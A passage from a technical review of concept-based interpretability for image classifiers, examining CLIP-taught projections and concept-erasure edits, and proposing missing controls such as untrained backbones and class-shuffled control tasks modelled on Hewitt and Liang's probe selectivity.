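where $v_c$ is the class's weight vector in the original last layer. The classifier uses the direction for class c to the extent that $w_k \cdot v_c$ differs from zero.

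But the edit doesn't test whether the direction is named correctly. In the mixing teacher example, suppose the classifier's "speedboat" score is 2b, with no weight on water. The projection's "boat" direction gives b and w equal weight, so removing it from the empty lake lowers both features by 0.75 and the speedboat score by 1.5. The classifier responds even though the lake had no boat to remove and most of its "boat" score came from water.

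Canizales and colleagues make their edits in CLIP's space and use a second map to return to the backbone. They report one comparison that works as a control. Erasing "wheels" lowered the wheel detector's average output from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing "ears", which the images didn't show, also lowered it to 0.84. More than half of the drop therefore occurred even with an irrelevant concept, probably in part because mapping to CLIP's space and back loses information. That leaves about 0.05 as the specific effect of erasing "wheels". The comparison covers only one pair of concepts, so we can't conclude much from it about the other explanations.

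They also split each group of images into two halves and compared the most frequent explanations. The overlap was high in most cases, and explanations covered a much smaller share of the images when several groups were mixed. Their method evidently finds something systematic about each group. But both halves went through the same CLIP model and the same two maps, so they would agree even if the explanations were wrong.

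The removal test by Balasubramanian and colleagues is still the strongest evidence of this kind, because removing "location" components changed accuracy on Waterbirds in the expected direction for each combination of bird and background. Neither team reports the effect of removing the same number of random components or an equally large random direction.

### Controls that nobody has run

No published study of CLIP-taught projections or aligners appears to test an untrained backbone, meaning the same architecture with random weights. This test would show how much of a concept score a network provides without having learned anything. It would probably provide some, especially for colour, because random filters preserve much of an image's colour information. If an untrained ResNet-50 reached a similarity of 0.5 for "red", a trained one's 0.6 would be much less impressive.

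Two results come closest. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched clustered random noise to trained networks, and Sammani and colleagues found that shuffling the classifier weights reduced scene recognition to chance. The audit's random projections are a different test, because they keep the trained backbone and replace only the concepts.

The other missing control comes from research on probes in language models. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training every probe on a meaningless task. For part-of-speech tagging, this control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, probes of the first layer were slightly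 better at tagging than probes of the second, but the second-layer probes were considerably more selective.

Shuffling CLIP's concept scores among the images gives a control that is far too easy to pass. With 2,048 features and 1.28 million images, a linear map would explain only about 0.16% of the variance in the shuffled scores, even on its training images. Shuffling the classes is closer to Hewitt and Liang's design. Each ImageNet class would get the average "striped" score of another class, chosen at random, plus the usual variation between images. For example, zebra images might get scores that vary around the teapot average.

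This control matters because a projection can match CLIP's scores well just by recognising the class. Suppose 60% of the variation in CLIP's "striped" scores lies between classes. An output that always returns the average score for the image's class then has a correlation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with CLIP's scores, and a cosine-cubed similarity of about 0.65 under the normal approximation. Any concept with more than about 36% of its variation between classes would pass the 0.45 cutoff this way. If the projection fits the shuffled classes as well as the real ones, its fit is no evidence that the backbone represents stripes.

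The control would take little work because the label-free method already saves the feature vectors and the concept matrix before training. The only new computation is training a second projection on the altered columns.
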